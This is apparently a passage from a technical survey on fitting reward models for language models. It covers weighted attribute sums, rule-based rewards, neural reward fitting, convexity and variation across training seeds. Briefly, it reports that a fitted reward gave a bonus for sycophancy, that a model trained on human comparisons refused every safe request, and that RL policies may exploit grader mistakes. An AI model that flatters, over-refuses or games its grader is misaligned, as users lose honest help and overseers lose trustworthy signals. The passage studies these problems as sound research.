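The fitted reward for Gemma had a positive weight on sycophancy, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The positive weight need not mean that Gemma ranked answers higher for being sycophantic, because many of the items overlap, and overlap alone can give a weight the wrong sign, as the near-duplicate safety measurements showed earlier. The remedy is the same whatever the reason for the weight, because a model trained on this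 reward would still be rewarded for sycophancy.

The correction subtracted a multiple of two scores, one for sycophancy and one for "performative independence", which means shifting answers away from the user's opinion. Penalising sycophancy alone could have favoured answers that contradict the user for the sake of it. To measure the effect, Gaebler and colleagues had each model rate the same text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The gap between the ratings shrank in all three models as the penalty grew, even for a type of text excluded from training. It did not disappear, partly because the grader's scores contain errors.

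A second experiment tested whether the reward would learn a bias added to the rankings. The language model recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Gaebler and colleagues took the preferences that went against gender stereotypes and reversed each with probability q, raising q in steps from 0 to 1. When neural reward models learned from these preferences, the language models trained with them gave more stereotyped job recommendations as q rose, and the bias spread to their film recommendations. Language models trained with the weighted sum changed little.

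The weighted sum resisted the bias because the relevant attribute measures whether a person's gender changes the recommendation, but not which gender benefits. No weight on that attribute can therefore express a preference for stereotypes. Other attributes could still carry the bias if they correlated with it. Being limited to these attributes would also stop the reward from learning a legitimate preference that none of them covers.

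The comparison was somewhat unfair to the neural models. They trained only on 400 of the altered preferences, while the weighted sum used 200 of them and about 600 unaltered rankings of other answers. This may explain some of the difference.

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with sign constraints on every item except the two political ones. The results were similar throughout, and the resistance to gender bias did not depend on the constraints. In a case like Gemma's sycophancy, a constraint rules out the bonus but doesn't guarantee a penalty, so a designer who wants a penalty still has to add it.

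These experiments test only a mild use of the reward, choosing from a fixed pool of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model would keep generating new answers in search of a higher score and might find ones that exploit the grader's mistakes, a problem discussed in a later section. Gaebler and colleagues trained each model once per setting, so their error margins reflect variation between test questions but not between training runs. They also adjusted only eight of the 89 weights.

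### Earlier sources of weights

Several predecessors of this approach got their weights in different ways. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used answer length and 13 criteria, such as factuality and readability, that a language model scored from 1 to 10. It rescaled these attributes to have the same spread, then fitted their weights to human comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model.

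To test the reward, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward was used to pick one. Claude 2, a language model that had no part in the scoring, then compared the picked answer with one chosen at random from the same 16. The table gives the picked answer's win rate on two public comparison datasets.

| Reward | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
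| Weighted sum, scored by Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Neural model, same data | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Neural model, more data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

On HH-RLHF, the weighted sum scored 0.154 higher than the neural model with the same data, and both used Flan-T5. Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone had a win rate of 0.707, so about three quarters of the gap came from using a language model as a grader and the rest from combining several attributes. The figures for GPT-3.5 come from a single trial.

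The fitted weights also depended on the grader. Readability had a weight of 0.184 when GPT-3.5 did the scoring and −0.120 when Flan-T5 did, although a higher score meant easier reading in both cases. Helpfulness had the largest weight with GPT-3.5 and almost none with Flan-T5. Most of the attributes correlate positively, so different weights can give similar rankings. Reading such weights as a measurement of what people value would be a mistake.

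OpenAI derived its weights from written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add a weighted sum to an existing neural reward that measures only helpfulness. The attributes are mostly a grader's estimates of the probability that a statement about the answer is true, such as "contains a short apology". Rules sort the possible answers to each kind of request into tiers. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, which ranks above giving the forbidden content. A language model wrote four answers of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts, and the weights minimise the average hinge loss over pairs of these answers:

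max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

R is the total reward, including the neural part. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss is convex in the weights, but it reaches zero once every better answer's reward is at least 1 higher than the worse answer's, so consistent rankings don't drive the weights to infinity. The weights still contain no information about how much worse one tier is than another.

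The required lead of 1 is in the units of the neural reward, which are arbitrary. According to *reward-lens* (2026), the average gap between a better and a worse answer is 4 to 10 units in the neural reward models Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. Weights fitted alongside Skywork's reward would far outweigh ArmoRM's, so a designer who replaces the neural reward has to refit the weights.

Mu and colleagues trained their models by reinforcement learning, which is a harder test than choosing from fixed pools. Members of the research team then judged the answers without knowing which model produced them.

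| Added to the helpfulness reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Weighted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, though not the safest model. They also need a capable grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%.

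*HelpSteer2* (2024) is a public dataset of human ratings. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reports that it has 10,679 prompts, each with two answers rated on five attributes. The ratings don't determine the weight of each attribute. *Steerable Pluralism* uses the ratings to define many different targets and tests how well a model can be steered towards each.

With a single weight per attribute, a weighted sum adds the same amount for each step up an attribute's rating scale, even though the steps are uneven. On HelpSteer2's correctness scale, an answer rated 2 mixes correct and incorrect information, one rated 3 contains nothing misleading but misses something, and one rated 4 is complete. A designer who minds false statements much more than omissions should give each level its own value, as the UTA method does.

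### Weights that vary with the prompt or the person

Length may improve a tutorial and spoil the answer to a yes-or-no question, so one fixed weight on length will be wrong for some prompts. ArmoRM, which *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes, lets the weights vary:

r = w₁(p)x₁ + … + w₁₉(p)x₁₉

Here p is the prompt, and x₁ to x₁₉ are scores for 19 objectives. A linear layer on top of a frozen language model predicts the scores. Fitting this layer is an ordinary least-squares problem, which can be solved on a CPU. Another network, the gate, computes the weights from the prompt.

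A gate adds products of prompt attributes and answer attributes to the reward, much as adding the product of speed and safety fixed the fit for the four agents. If each answer attribute's weight were a weighted sum of the prompt's attributes, the reward would still be linear in the numbers being fitted, and the usual losses would stay convex. But even this simple gate would have 4,096 · 19, or about 78,000, weights to fit, because the underlying language model represents a prompt with 4,096 numbers. A gate with several layers would also make the losses non-convex.

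*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), by Barreto and colleagues, proposes learning one set of attributes for everyone and separate weights for each person. Learning the attributes and weights together is not a convex problem, because the reward multiplies one by the other. But once the attributes are fixed, fitting a new person's weights is a small logistic regression on that person's comparisons.

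A designer could fit each person's weights separately and then average them to avoid the problem in the previous section's grant example, where pooling everyone's comparisons hid a large benefit to a minority. The designer would need to account for differences in scale, because the Bradley-Terry model gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently, and a plain average would give those people more influence.

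Learned attributes are also hard to interpret. Replacing two attributes, with weights w₁ and w₂, by their sum and difference leaves every answer's reward unchanged if the new weights are (w₁ + w₂)/2 and (w₁ − w₂)/2. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so a personal weight on a learned attribute has no meaning by itself, unlike a weight on a named attribute such as factuality.

Rubric rewards change the attributes for every question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025), a language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a list of weighted criteria, each labelled "Essential", "Important", "Optional" or "Pitfall". The weights come from instructions and judgement, not from a fit to preferences. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that such rewards make reinforcement learning possible for tasks without a checkable answer.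 They can also help where answers are checkable, by penalising bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

The instructions define an essential criterion as one that an answer must meet to be valid, but a weighted sum may not enforce this. Suppose one essential criterion has a weight of 5 and three important ones have a weight of 3 each. An answer that meets only the important criteria scores 9, while one that meets only the essential criterion scores 5. To prevent this, the essential weight must exceed the sum of all the others, or the reward must multiply the rest of the score by the score on the essential criterion.

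### Choosing between kinds of weights

Mu and colleagues compared fitted weights with hand-set ones. They sorted answers into five classes and gave these evenly spaced weights, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for one with forbidden content. They tested these weights both unscaled and multiplied by ten. Models trained with hand-set weights generally refused more safe requests than models trained with fitted weights, though some were safer. With the larger weights, the model was about as safe as the one trained on human comparisons and refused far fewer safe requests. Hand-set weights can therefore work well, but the designer has to find the right overall size by training a model for each size tried.

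Fitting a single set of weights takes little data. Go and colleagues fitted their 14 weights to separate halves of a dataset, and the two rewards agreed closely once each was fitted to about 500 comparisons. About 300 prompts per category were enough for Mu and colleagues to fit roughly 20 weights. They also needed people to label 518 answers, but only to tune the grader, which they would have had to do even if they had set the weights by hand.

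Weights that depend on the prompt can match preferences that a single set of weights cannot. ArmoRM, which uses a gate to set the weights for each prompt, scored 89.0 out of 100 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. That result doesn't show how much of the performance comes from the gate rather than the attributes or the underlying language model. A gate needs training data from a wide range of prompts because it has to learn when each attribute matters.

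A single set of weights, fitted or hand-set, is the easiest to correct. The designer can see a positive weight on sycophancy at once and change it without new data, though the language model still needs retraining. If a gate sets the weights for each prompt, the weight on sycophancy might be negative on most prompts and positive on a few, so the designer would have to check many prompts to find the fault. If each question has its own rubric, the weights are spread over thousands of lists, and the designer has to change the instructions and generate the lists again to correct them.

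### When a neural reward model fits better

A neural reward model needs no list of attributes, which helps when nobody can write a good one. Mu and colleagues say their rules suit behaviour that is easy to state and would be harder to apply to the quality of an essay. The amount of training data also matters. In experiments by Go and colleagues, a neural model trained on a larger dataset beat both weighted sums on HH-RLHF, but on SHP it lost to the weighted sum that used GPT-3.5.

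With little data, the neural model can fail badly when it must choose among many answers. Go and colleagues used another reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and picked the best of up to 256 answers with each fitted reward. The average fitted reward and the average true reward should rise together as the number of answers grows. Their rank correlation was 0.93 on both datasets for the weighted sum with Flan-T5, but for the neural model it was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP.

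The main drawback of a neural reward is that nobody can see or edit how it arrives at a score. The first language model that Mu and colleagues trained using human comparisons refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. To fix this, they had to add refusals to the data and retrain both models. With the weighted rules, refusing a safe request lowers the reward directly.

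Some neural reward models write a critique before they choose an answer, but the critique may not reliably explain the choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report that 20 to 30% of correct choices come with flawed critiques. They judged a critique mainly by whether it made the same central points as a person's, so some of the "flawed" ones may give other valid reasons. The problem may also apply to weighted sums, because their attribute scores usually come from the same kind of model. The weights show exactly how the scores combine, but not why the model gave an answer a particular score.

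A designer can also combine weighted attributes with a neural reward, as Mu and colleagues do by leaving general quality to the neural reward. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four measured attributes to ten neural reward models: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the neural models alone scored below 0.74 on HH-RLHF, and the best combined model reached 0.84. The networks already read the text from which all four attributes can be computed, so they had evidently not learned to make full use of it. But the combined reward also multiplies the attributes by the network's internal values, so the weight on length no longer gives the whole effect of length, and changing that weight would not fully correct a preference for long answers.

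## Reward models that are not linear in their weights

When a designer fits a weighted sum and no small change to the weights improves the fit, those weights are the best possible. A neural reward model doesn't have this guarantee because it learns its attributes and their weights together. Gradient methods usually reach a low loss anyway, but two training runs on the same data can produce models that assign different rewards to new cases.

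### What gradient methods still guarantee

Fitting the reward v·w·x to a target of 1 at x = 1 gives the loss (vw − 1)², which was the first section's example of a non-convex loss. Its partial derivatives are 2(vw − 1)w with respect to v and 2(vw − 1)v with respect to w. Both are zero at (v, w) = (0, 0), so a gradient method that starts there never moves. The loss at that point is 1, although (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit the target perfectly.

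The point (0, 0) is a saddle. The loss falls if v and w move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. With small steps, a gradient method ends at the saddle only if it starts with v exactly equal to −w, which a random start almost never does. From any other start, it reaches a perfect fit. A non-convex loss can therefore be easy to minimise, but gradient methods don't guarantee this in general.

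The general guarantee is weaker. Suppose the curvature of the loss never exceeds ℓ in size and the step size α is at most 1/ℓ. Each step then lowers the loss by at least α/2 times the squared length of the gradient. The loss can't fall below zero, so these reductions can't add up to more than the starting loss L₀. After T steps,

smallest squared gradient length so far ≤ 2L₀ / (αT)

With a starting loss of 1 and a step size of 0.1, at least one of the first 2,000 steps has a gradient of length at most 0.1. The method therefore approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but that point may be a minimum, a saddle or a plateau, and the bound doesn't limit how far the loss is above the best possible.

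The condition on the step size is also harder to meet than for a weighted sum, where the curvature of the squared loss is the same everywhere. In the example, the largest curvature at a perfect fit is 2(v² + w²). This is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both give the same reward for every x. The step size must be below 2 divided by the largest curvature, so training with a step size of 0.1 can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

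### Why large networks usually fit well

Many neural networks pass each weighted sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. This creates a worse problem than a saddle. If the reward is v · max(0, w·x) and w is negative, the reward at x = 1 is 0, and small changes to v or w don't affect it. The loss is 1 on the half of the plane of possible weights where w is negative, and a gradient method that starts there never changes the weights.

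Suppose v and w start as independent draws from the same narrow normal distribution around zero. With very small steps, gradient descent then fits the target with probability 3/8. Adding more units of the same kind helps because only one of them needs a good start. The chance that 20 units all fail is (5/8)²⁰, or less than one in 10,000. One unit could represent the target, so the other 19 only make a good fit easy to find. Networks with many more weights than the data require are called over-parameterised.

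Very wide networks are also easier to fit because each weight needs to move only slightly. Suppose the reward at x = 1 is the sum of 10,000 products vⱼwⱼ, divided by 100. Every weight starts at 1 or −1, and the sum starts at zero. Moving each weight by 0.005 in the right direction raises the reward to 1. Over such a small range the reward is nearly linear in the weights, so the squared loss is nearly convex. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, cite several proofs that gradient descent from a random start can fit every training case as the width approaches infinity.

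The small movements also limit what this theory explains. If the hidden weights barely change, the network keeps roughly the random attributes it started with and learns only how to combine them. Pilanci and Ergen note that experiments with this approximation don't fully account for the success of real networks. Reward models usually start from a trained language model, not from random weights. A network that can fit every training case can also fit the designer's mistakes, including a target of 5 typed in place of 0.5.

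### Fitting only the last layer

The final step of a typical neural reward model is a weighted sum. *reward-lens* writes it as r = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers the language model computes at the end of the answer (4,096 of them in Skywork). If the designer keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits only w, the entries of h are ordinary attributes and the Bradley-Terry loss is convex again.

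Fitting 4,096 weights would take roughly 60,000 to 80,000 comparisons under Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per attribute. A ridge penalty can reduce that number because many of the entries overlap.

As with other learned attributes, the fitted weights are hard to interpret. *reward-lens* tries to trace the reward back through the network. Each of Skywork's 32 layers has two parts that add something to h, so the reward splits exactly into 64 contributions plus one from the input. The last few layers contribute most. To test whether those layers matter most, *reward-lens* replaced each part's output on the better answer with its output on the worse one and measured the change in reward. On one pair of answers, the largest contribution was 5.60, from a part of the last layer, but replacing that part had almost no effect. Replacing a part of the first layer changed the reward by 30.31.

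The rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.256 over three pairs. Three pairs is a very small sample, and large effects are expected in early layers because changing one disturbs everything after it. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using w to decide which part of a network to correct.

Fitting the last layer works only if the fixed attributes contain the relevant information. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues teach a robot its attributes separately, then fit the reward. In their example, a person wants a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop. The person starts with the arm above the laptop and guides it away, so the value of the attribute "close to the laptop" should fall at every step. Ten recorded positions give 45 ordered pairs for training a small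 network to measure that attribute. The robot then learns from demonstrations or corrections how much the attribute matters.

Without the separate lesson, a single demonstration has too many possible explanations, since the person might care about the laptop, keeping the cup upright or moving in curves. Bobu and colleagues found that their method usually beat a network that learned the whole reward from raw positions, though the results were less clear when novices taught the attributes in simulation.

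### Convex versions of two-layer networks

A small ReLU network can match the targets of all four agents, which no weighted sum of speed and safety can do:

r = max(0, 0.5 · speed + 0.5 · safety) − 0.3 · max(0, speed − safety)

It gives A, B, C and D exactly 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 0. The designer doesn't have to supply speed times safety as an attribute, but ordinary training has to find these weights by minimising a non-convex loss.

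Pilanci and Ergen showed that a convex problem has the same lowest loss as the network's training problem. In a fixed set of cases, a hidden unit is active on some and outputs zero on the rest. Once that pattern is fixed, the unit's output is linear in its weights. Only six patterns are possible for the four agents. For example, no unit can be active on C alone, because a weighted sum that is positive for C must also be positive for A or B.

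The convex problem gives each possible pattern p two lists of weights, a for a unit that adds to the reward and b for one that subtracts from it. It then minimises

½ Σ (r(xⁱ) − Uⁱ)² + β Σ (‖aₚ‖ + ‖bₚ‖)

where r(xⁱ) is the sum of (aₚ − bₚ)·xⁱ over the patterns that are active on case i, ‖a‖ is the length of a list and β sets the strength of the penalty. Linear constraints ensure that each list really produces its own pattern. The penalty sets most lists to zero, and each remaining list becomes one hidden unit. The lowest loss equals that of an ordinary two-layer network with a ridge penalty, provided the network has enough hidden units. It never needs more than one unit per case plus one.

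The number of patterns makes this expensive. For n cases and k attributes, it can reach

2 · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, k − 1)]

where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n − 1. A thousand cases with two attributes give up to 2,000 patterns, but with ten attributes they give up to about 5 · 10²¹. According to Pilanci and Ergen, no method can avoid exponential growth in the number of attributes unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

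In practice, people solve the problem for a random sample of patterns. Pilanci and Ergen report that this often worked better than ordinary gradient training in their experiments. *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that the sampled problem has the same lowest loss as the full problem if the sample includes the patterns of an optimal network, though a designer can't know in advance whether it does.

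The exact result also covers only shallow networks, so it can't replace training a whole language model. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, put a two-layer network on top of a fixed language model. Their method, COALA, has two stages, each a convex problem. It first trains both layers to classify answers as preferred or rejected, using a squared loss and sampled patterns. It then fixes the first layer and refits the second with a logistic loss.

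The experiments compared COALA with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The automated results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, with another language model as the judge. The human results are each method's share of the votes when 107 people chose among four methods.

| Test | COALA | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Automated win rate, tutoring | 40.9% | 40.7% |
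| Automated win rate, film reviews | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| Automated win rate, general instructions | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| Human votes, tutoring | 39.1% | 28.8% |
| Human votes, film reviews | 42.7% | 24.8% |

COALA used about 18% as much computation as DPO on the tutoring data. This is promising for reducing training computation, but it is weaker evidence that convexity helps. The second stage finds weights that are optimal only for the first layer it inherits, which was trained on a different loss. The proof that the second stage is convex also sets the rejected answer's score to one minus the preferred answer's. This turns each comparison into a single labelled example, much like the classifiers of Sun and colleagues. The added network predicts which answer wins and leaves the language model's probabilities unchanged, so the win rates depend on more than how well the network fits the comparisons.

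The classification results help distinguish errors caused by the search from errors caused by the attributes. On the general instructions, the first stage with Llama-3.1-8B classified 57.7% of answers correctly with the convex solver and 51.2% with AdamW, a standard gradient method. Guessing would give 50%. The better search helped, but even a near-optimal fit was poor. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that a fixed language model may not encode some distinctions, such as fine differences in creative style.

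### When gradients are missing or useless

Some reward functions have no useful slope with respect to their parameters. Suppose four agents have safety scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and targets of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The reward is 1 if safety is at least t and 0 otherwise, and the designer wants to fit t. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 fits all four targets exactly. At t = 0.3 the squared loss is 1, but a small change in t changes no agent's reward, so the slope of the loss is zero.

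A smooth approximation replaces the jump with a logistic curve, σ((safety − t)/τ), where τ sets the width. With τ = 0.1, the slope at t = 0.3 is about −3.9, so a gradient method correctly raises the threshold. But the approximate reward is wrong near the threshold. At t = 0.5, the agent with a safety of 0.4 gets 0.27 instead of 0, and the one with 0.6 gets 0.73 instead of 1. Setting τ to 0.01 nearly eliminates these errors but also shrinks the slope at t = 0.3 to about −0.009. A common compromise is to start with a wide curve and narrow it during training.

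Trying one value in each gap between neighbouring cases is a simpler way to fit a single threshold. Decision trees, which score a case using a series of yes-or-no questions about its attributes, are usually fitted this way. The standard algorithm tries every possible first question, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats the search within each resulting group. For the original four agents, it produces a tree that splits on safety, then speed, and fits all the targets.

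This step-by-step search can miss good trees. If a designer wants safe agents to be fast and unsafe ones to be slow, the targets might be 1 for C and D and 0 for A and B. Neither question lowers the loss on its own, but asking both fits the targets perfectly. Searching all possible trees would find the tree that asks both, but the number of trees grows exponentially with depth. Bobu and colleagues mention an earlier method that built robot rewards from regression trees. It still needed hand-made attributes, and it did much worse than later methods when non-experts supplied the data.

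Kinks are less serious than jumps. The hinge loss, the absolute loss and ReLUs have a slope everywhere except at isolated points, where a subgradient method can use any value between the slopes on either side. If the loss is convex, steps that shrink at a suitable rate still lead to the minimum. But to make the remaining error ten times smaller, the method may need a hundred times as many steps, while gradient descent on a smooth convex loss needs at most about ten times as many.

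Gradient methods can also fail when the reward must obey a hard rule, such as ranking every preferred option higher, because a set of weights either satisfies a comparison or fails it. *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (2025) replaces such rules with a hinge loss so that standard training works. The loss penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, so the fit may break one comparison to satisfy others better. That is acceptable for noisy preferences but not for a rule that the designer never wants broken.

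A language model used as a grader may be a black box, which returns scores but no slopes. This doesn't matter if the designer only fits weights to its scores. It does matter if the designer wants to adjust something inside the grader, such as the wording of its instructions. Two kinds of search need only the loss:

- Evolutionary search tries random variations, keeps the ones with the lowest loss and varies those again.
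- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far, then tries settings that the model predicts will do well or is unsure about.

Evolutionary search is simple and easy to run in parallel, but random changes are inefficient when there are many weights. With 4,096 weights, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the direction of steepest descent is typically about 1/64. Estimating the slopes one weight at a time would take 4,097 evaluations of the loss per step, whereas neural network software computes the whole gradient with only as much computation as a few evaluations. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer evaluations than evolutionary search, which suits cases where each evaluation requires training an agent, but it usually works well only for a few dozen weights at most. Neither method can confirm that it has found the best weights. Gradients may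 also be missing because a small change in the weights makes the agent switch policies, as a later section explains.

### How much reward models differ between training runs

More than one network fits the four agents exactly. Replacing speed − safety with speed − 2 · safety in the second unit of the earlier network gives the same four rewards. But a fast agent with a safety of 0.5 gets 0.75 from the new network and 0.6 from the old one. Both networks fit the data equally well, so the value that training produces depends on the penalty, the starting weights and the order of the cases. Changing the random seed, the number that initialises a computer's random choices, can therefore change the reward.

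Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this in reward models built on T5, an older family of language models. They pretrained five copies of T5 at each of three sizes, using a different seed for each copy, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. This was true at every size, for both summaries of Reddit posts and helpful dialogue.

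Some of these disagreements may be near-ties, which would matter little. But when one reward model chose the answers, models with different pretraining seeds scored them much lower on average. Models with the same pretraining seed gave scores closer to the first model's, so a designer who repeats only the fine-tuning will underestimate the uncertainty. The disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning moved the language model towards answers that one reward model scored highly.

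Raw scores can exaggerate how much reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't fix a zero point for that prompt, so two models can rank every answer identically and still give different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

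The effect of seeds varies with the task. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports results for five seeds on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The spread in the test's "Ties" category was 0.072 with different seeds and 0.008 with one fixed seed, so most of it came from random choices in training rather than from the hardware. In machine learning more generally, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that models with similar accuracy can give conflicting predictions on up to about half of cases, but that some sources of randomness, such as shuffling the data, produced many accurate models that mostly agreed.

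The choice of base model can bias a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", more than those built on Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when they trained both kinds on the same preference data with the same settings, and it was already present in the base models. Retraining a reward model from the same base with new seeds would not reveal this bias, because every copy would inherit it.

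## Rewards that curve in their attributes

A designer may think that the first gains in safety matter more than later ones. A reward can express this by curving in safety while staying linear in its weights, so the designer doesn't need a neural network. But with a curved reward, the designer can no longer average the attributes first and then score the averages.

### Fixed curves with free weights

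Suppose another designer gives targets of 0, 0.5 and 1 to slow agents with safety scores of 0, 0.25 and 1. The best straight line through zero gives the middle agent about 0.26, roughly half its target. The reward w · √safety fits all three exactly with w = 1. Because √safety is a fixed attribute, the squared loss and the Bradley-Terry loss are still convex in w.

A designer who doesn't know the right curve can build one from straight pieces, as the UTA method does. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, write these curves as weighted sums. They divide the attribute's range into segments and record what fraction of each segment lies below a case's score. With two equal segments, a safety score of 0.7 covers the first segment and 40% of the second, so it is recorded as (1, 0.4). Each weight is the value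 gained across one segment. With weights of 0.35 and 0.15, the safety score has a value of 0.35 + 0.4 · 0.15 = 0.41.

Least squares, logistic regression or a linear program can fit these weights. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016), which uses polynomials instead, attributes the popularity of straight pieces to linear programming solvers. With many short pieces, the curve can follow noise in the targets. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalise differences in slope between neighbouring pieces, which pulls the curve towards a straight line.

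The fit is convex only if the designer fixes the curves in advance. Suppose the reward is w · xᵃ, with both w and a adjustable, and the only case has x = 0.25 and a target of 0.5. Then w = 1 with a = 0.5 fits exactly, and so does w = 2 with a = 1. Halfway between them, w = 1.5 with a = 0.75 gives 0.53, so the loss is higher there than at either end. A simple remedy is to try several exponents and fit w separately for each.

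### Forcing a shape

Noise in the targets can make the fitted curve fall where the designer knows it should rise. Non-negative weights on increasing functions prevent this, and non-negative weights on concave functions guarantee a concave reward. If the curve is built from straight pieces of equal length, it never falls when every weight is at least zero, and it is concave when no weight is larger than the one before. All these constraints are linear in the weights, so the fitting problem stays convex.

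The functions min(x, c), which rise up to c and are flat afterwards, achieve both at once. The curve with weights of 0.35 and 0.15 is the same as 0.4 · min(x, 0.5) + 0.3 · min(x, 1). The same approach can cover some interactions between attributes. The smaller of speed and safety is a concave, increasing function of the two, and

0.2 · speed + 0.5 · safety + 0.3 · min(speed, safety)

gives all four original agents their exact targets.

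A shape constraint also limits the scores of agents outside the data. Suppose a curve reaches 0.35 at x = 0.5 and 0.5 at x = 1. Its value at x = 2 could be anything without a constraint, but it must be between 0.5 and 0.8 if the curve is concave and never falls.

The concavity constraint can be wrong, however. If the targets at safety levels of 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 0.2 and 0.5, the second half of the range is worth more than the first. The best concave fit through zero is then a straight line, which gives 0.24 and 0.48 instead of 0.2 and 0.5. A fitted curve that lies at the limit of its constraint is a reason to ask the designer more questions.

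Neural networks can also be built to guarantee a convex or concave reward. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) requires non-negative weights between hidden layers and a convex, non-decreasing activation function, such as the ReLU. The output is then convex in the inputs, because each layer takes non-negative sums of convex functions and applies a function that preserves convexity. Weights applied directly to the inputs may have any sign. *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) notes that if these weights are also non-negative, the output never falls as an input rises. A designer can get a concave, increasing reward from such a network by reversing the signs of its inputs and output.

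These networks are convex in the attributes but not in the weights, so training them remains a non-convex problem, as Amos and colleagues note. This is true even when the weights are non-negative. For example, the product v · w equals 1 at both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but about 1.56 halfway between them. The benefit comes later, when someone searches for the attributes with the highest reward. If the reward is concave and any mixture of two attainable attribute lists is also attainable, every local maximum is a global one.

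### Jensen's inequality as a fitting error

Suppose utility is the square root of x, and a policy has an even chance of x = 0 or x = 1. Its expected utility is 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The average x is also 0.5, but a reward that takes the square root of this average gives the policy 0.71. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any concave function u:

E[u(x)] ≤ u(E[x])

For a convex function the inequality is reversed, and for a linear one the two sides are equal.

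This error can hide the curve completely. Suppose utility is the square root of x, but the designer records only each policy's average x and expected utility, and every policy in the data leads to either x = 0 or x = 1. A policy with a 30% chance of reaching 1 has an average x and an expected utility of 0.3. The two are equal for every other chance as well, so the data lie exactly on a straight line. A designer who fits that line will give a policy that always reaches x = 0.5 a reward of 0.5, although its utility is 0.71. Fitting a square root to the averages also fails, because the averages lie on a line.

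The solution is to apply the curve to each outcome before averaging. The average of √x is 0.5 for the policy with even chances and 0.71 for the policy that always reaches 0.5, so a weight of 1 is right for both. A designer who plans to fit a curved reward must therefore keep the individual outcomes, because the average of x doesn't determine the average of √x.

The size of the error depends on how much the outcomes vary. If the policy leads to 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0 or 1, the square root of the average is too high by only about 0.004. Averages are a reasonable shortcut when outcomes vary little or the curve is nearly straight over their range.

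### Expected utility or the utility of an average

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a separate reward for each objective, researchers calculate "expected scalarised returns" by applying the utility to the totals from each run and then averaging. They calculate "scalarised expected returns" by averaging the totals first and then applying the utility. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends averaging utilities if the user's utility comes from a single run of the policy, and averaging totals first if it comes from many runs.

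*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A patient goes through a treatment once, so the utility of the average patient's outcome is of little use to them. A company that edits large numbers of videos every day cares about its average power use, throughput and delay, so it can apply its utility function to those averages. The second case is still compatible with expected utility theory if the outcome is the whole day's work. The average over thousands of videos is almost certain, so its utility is almost the same as its expected utility.

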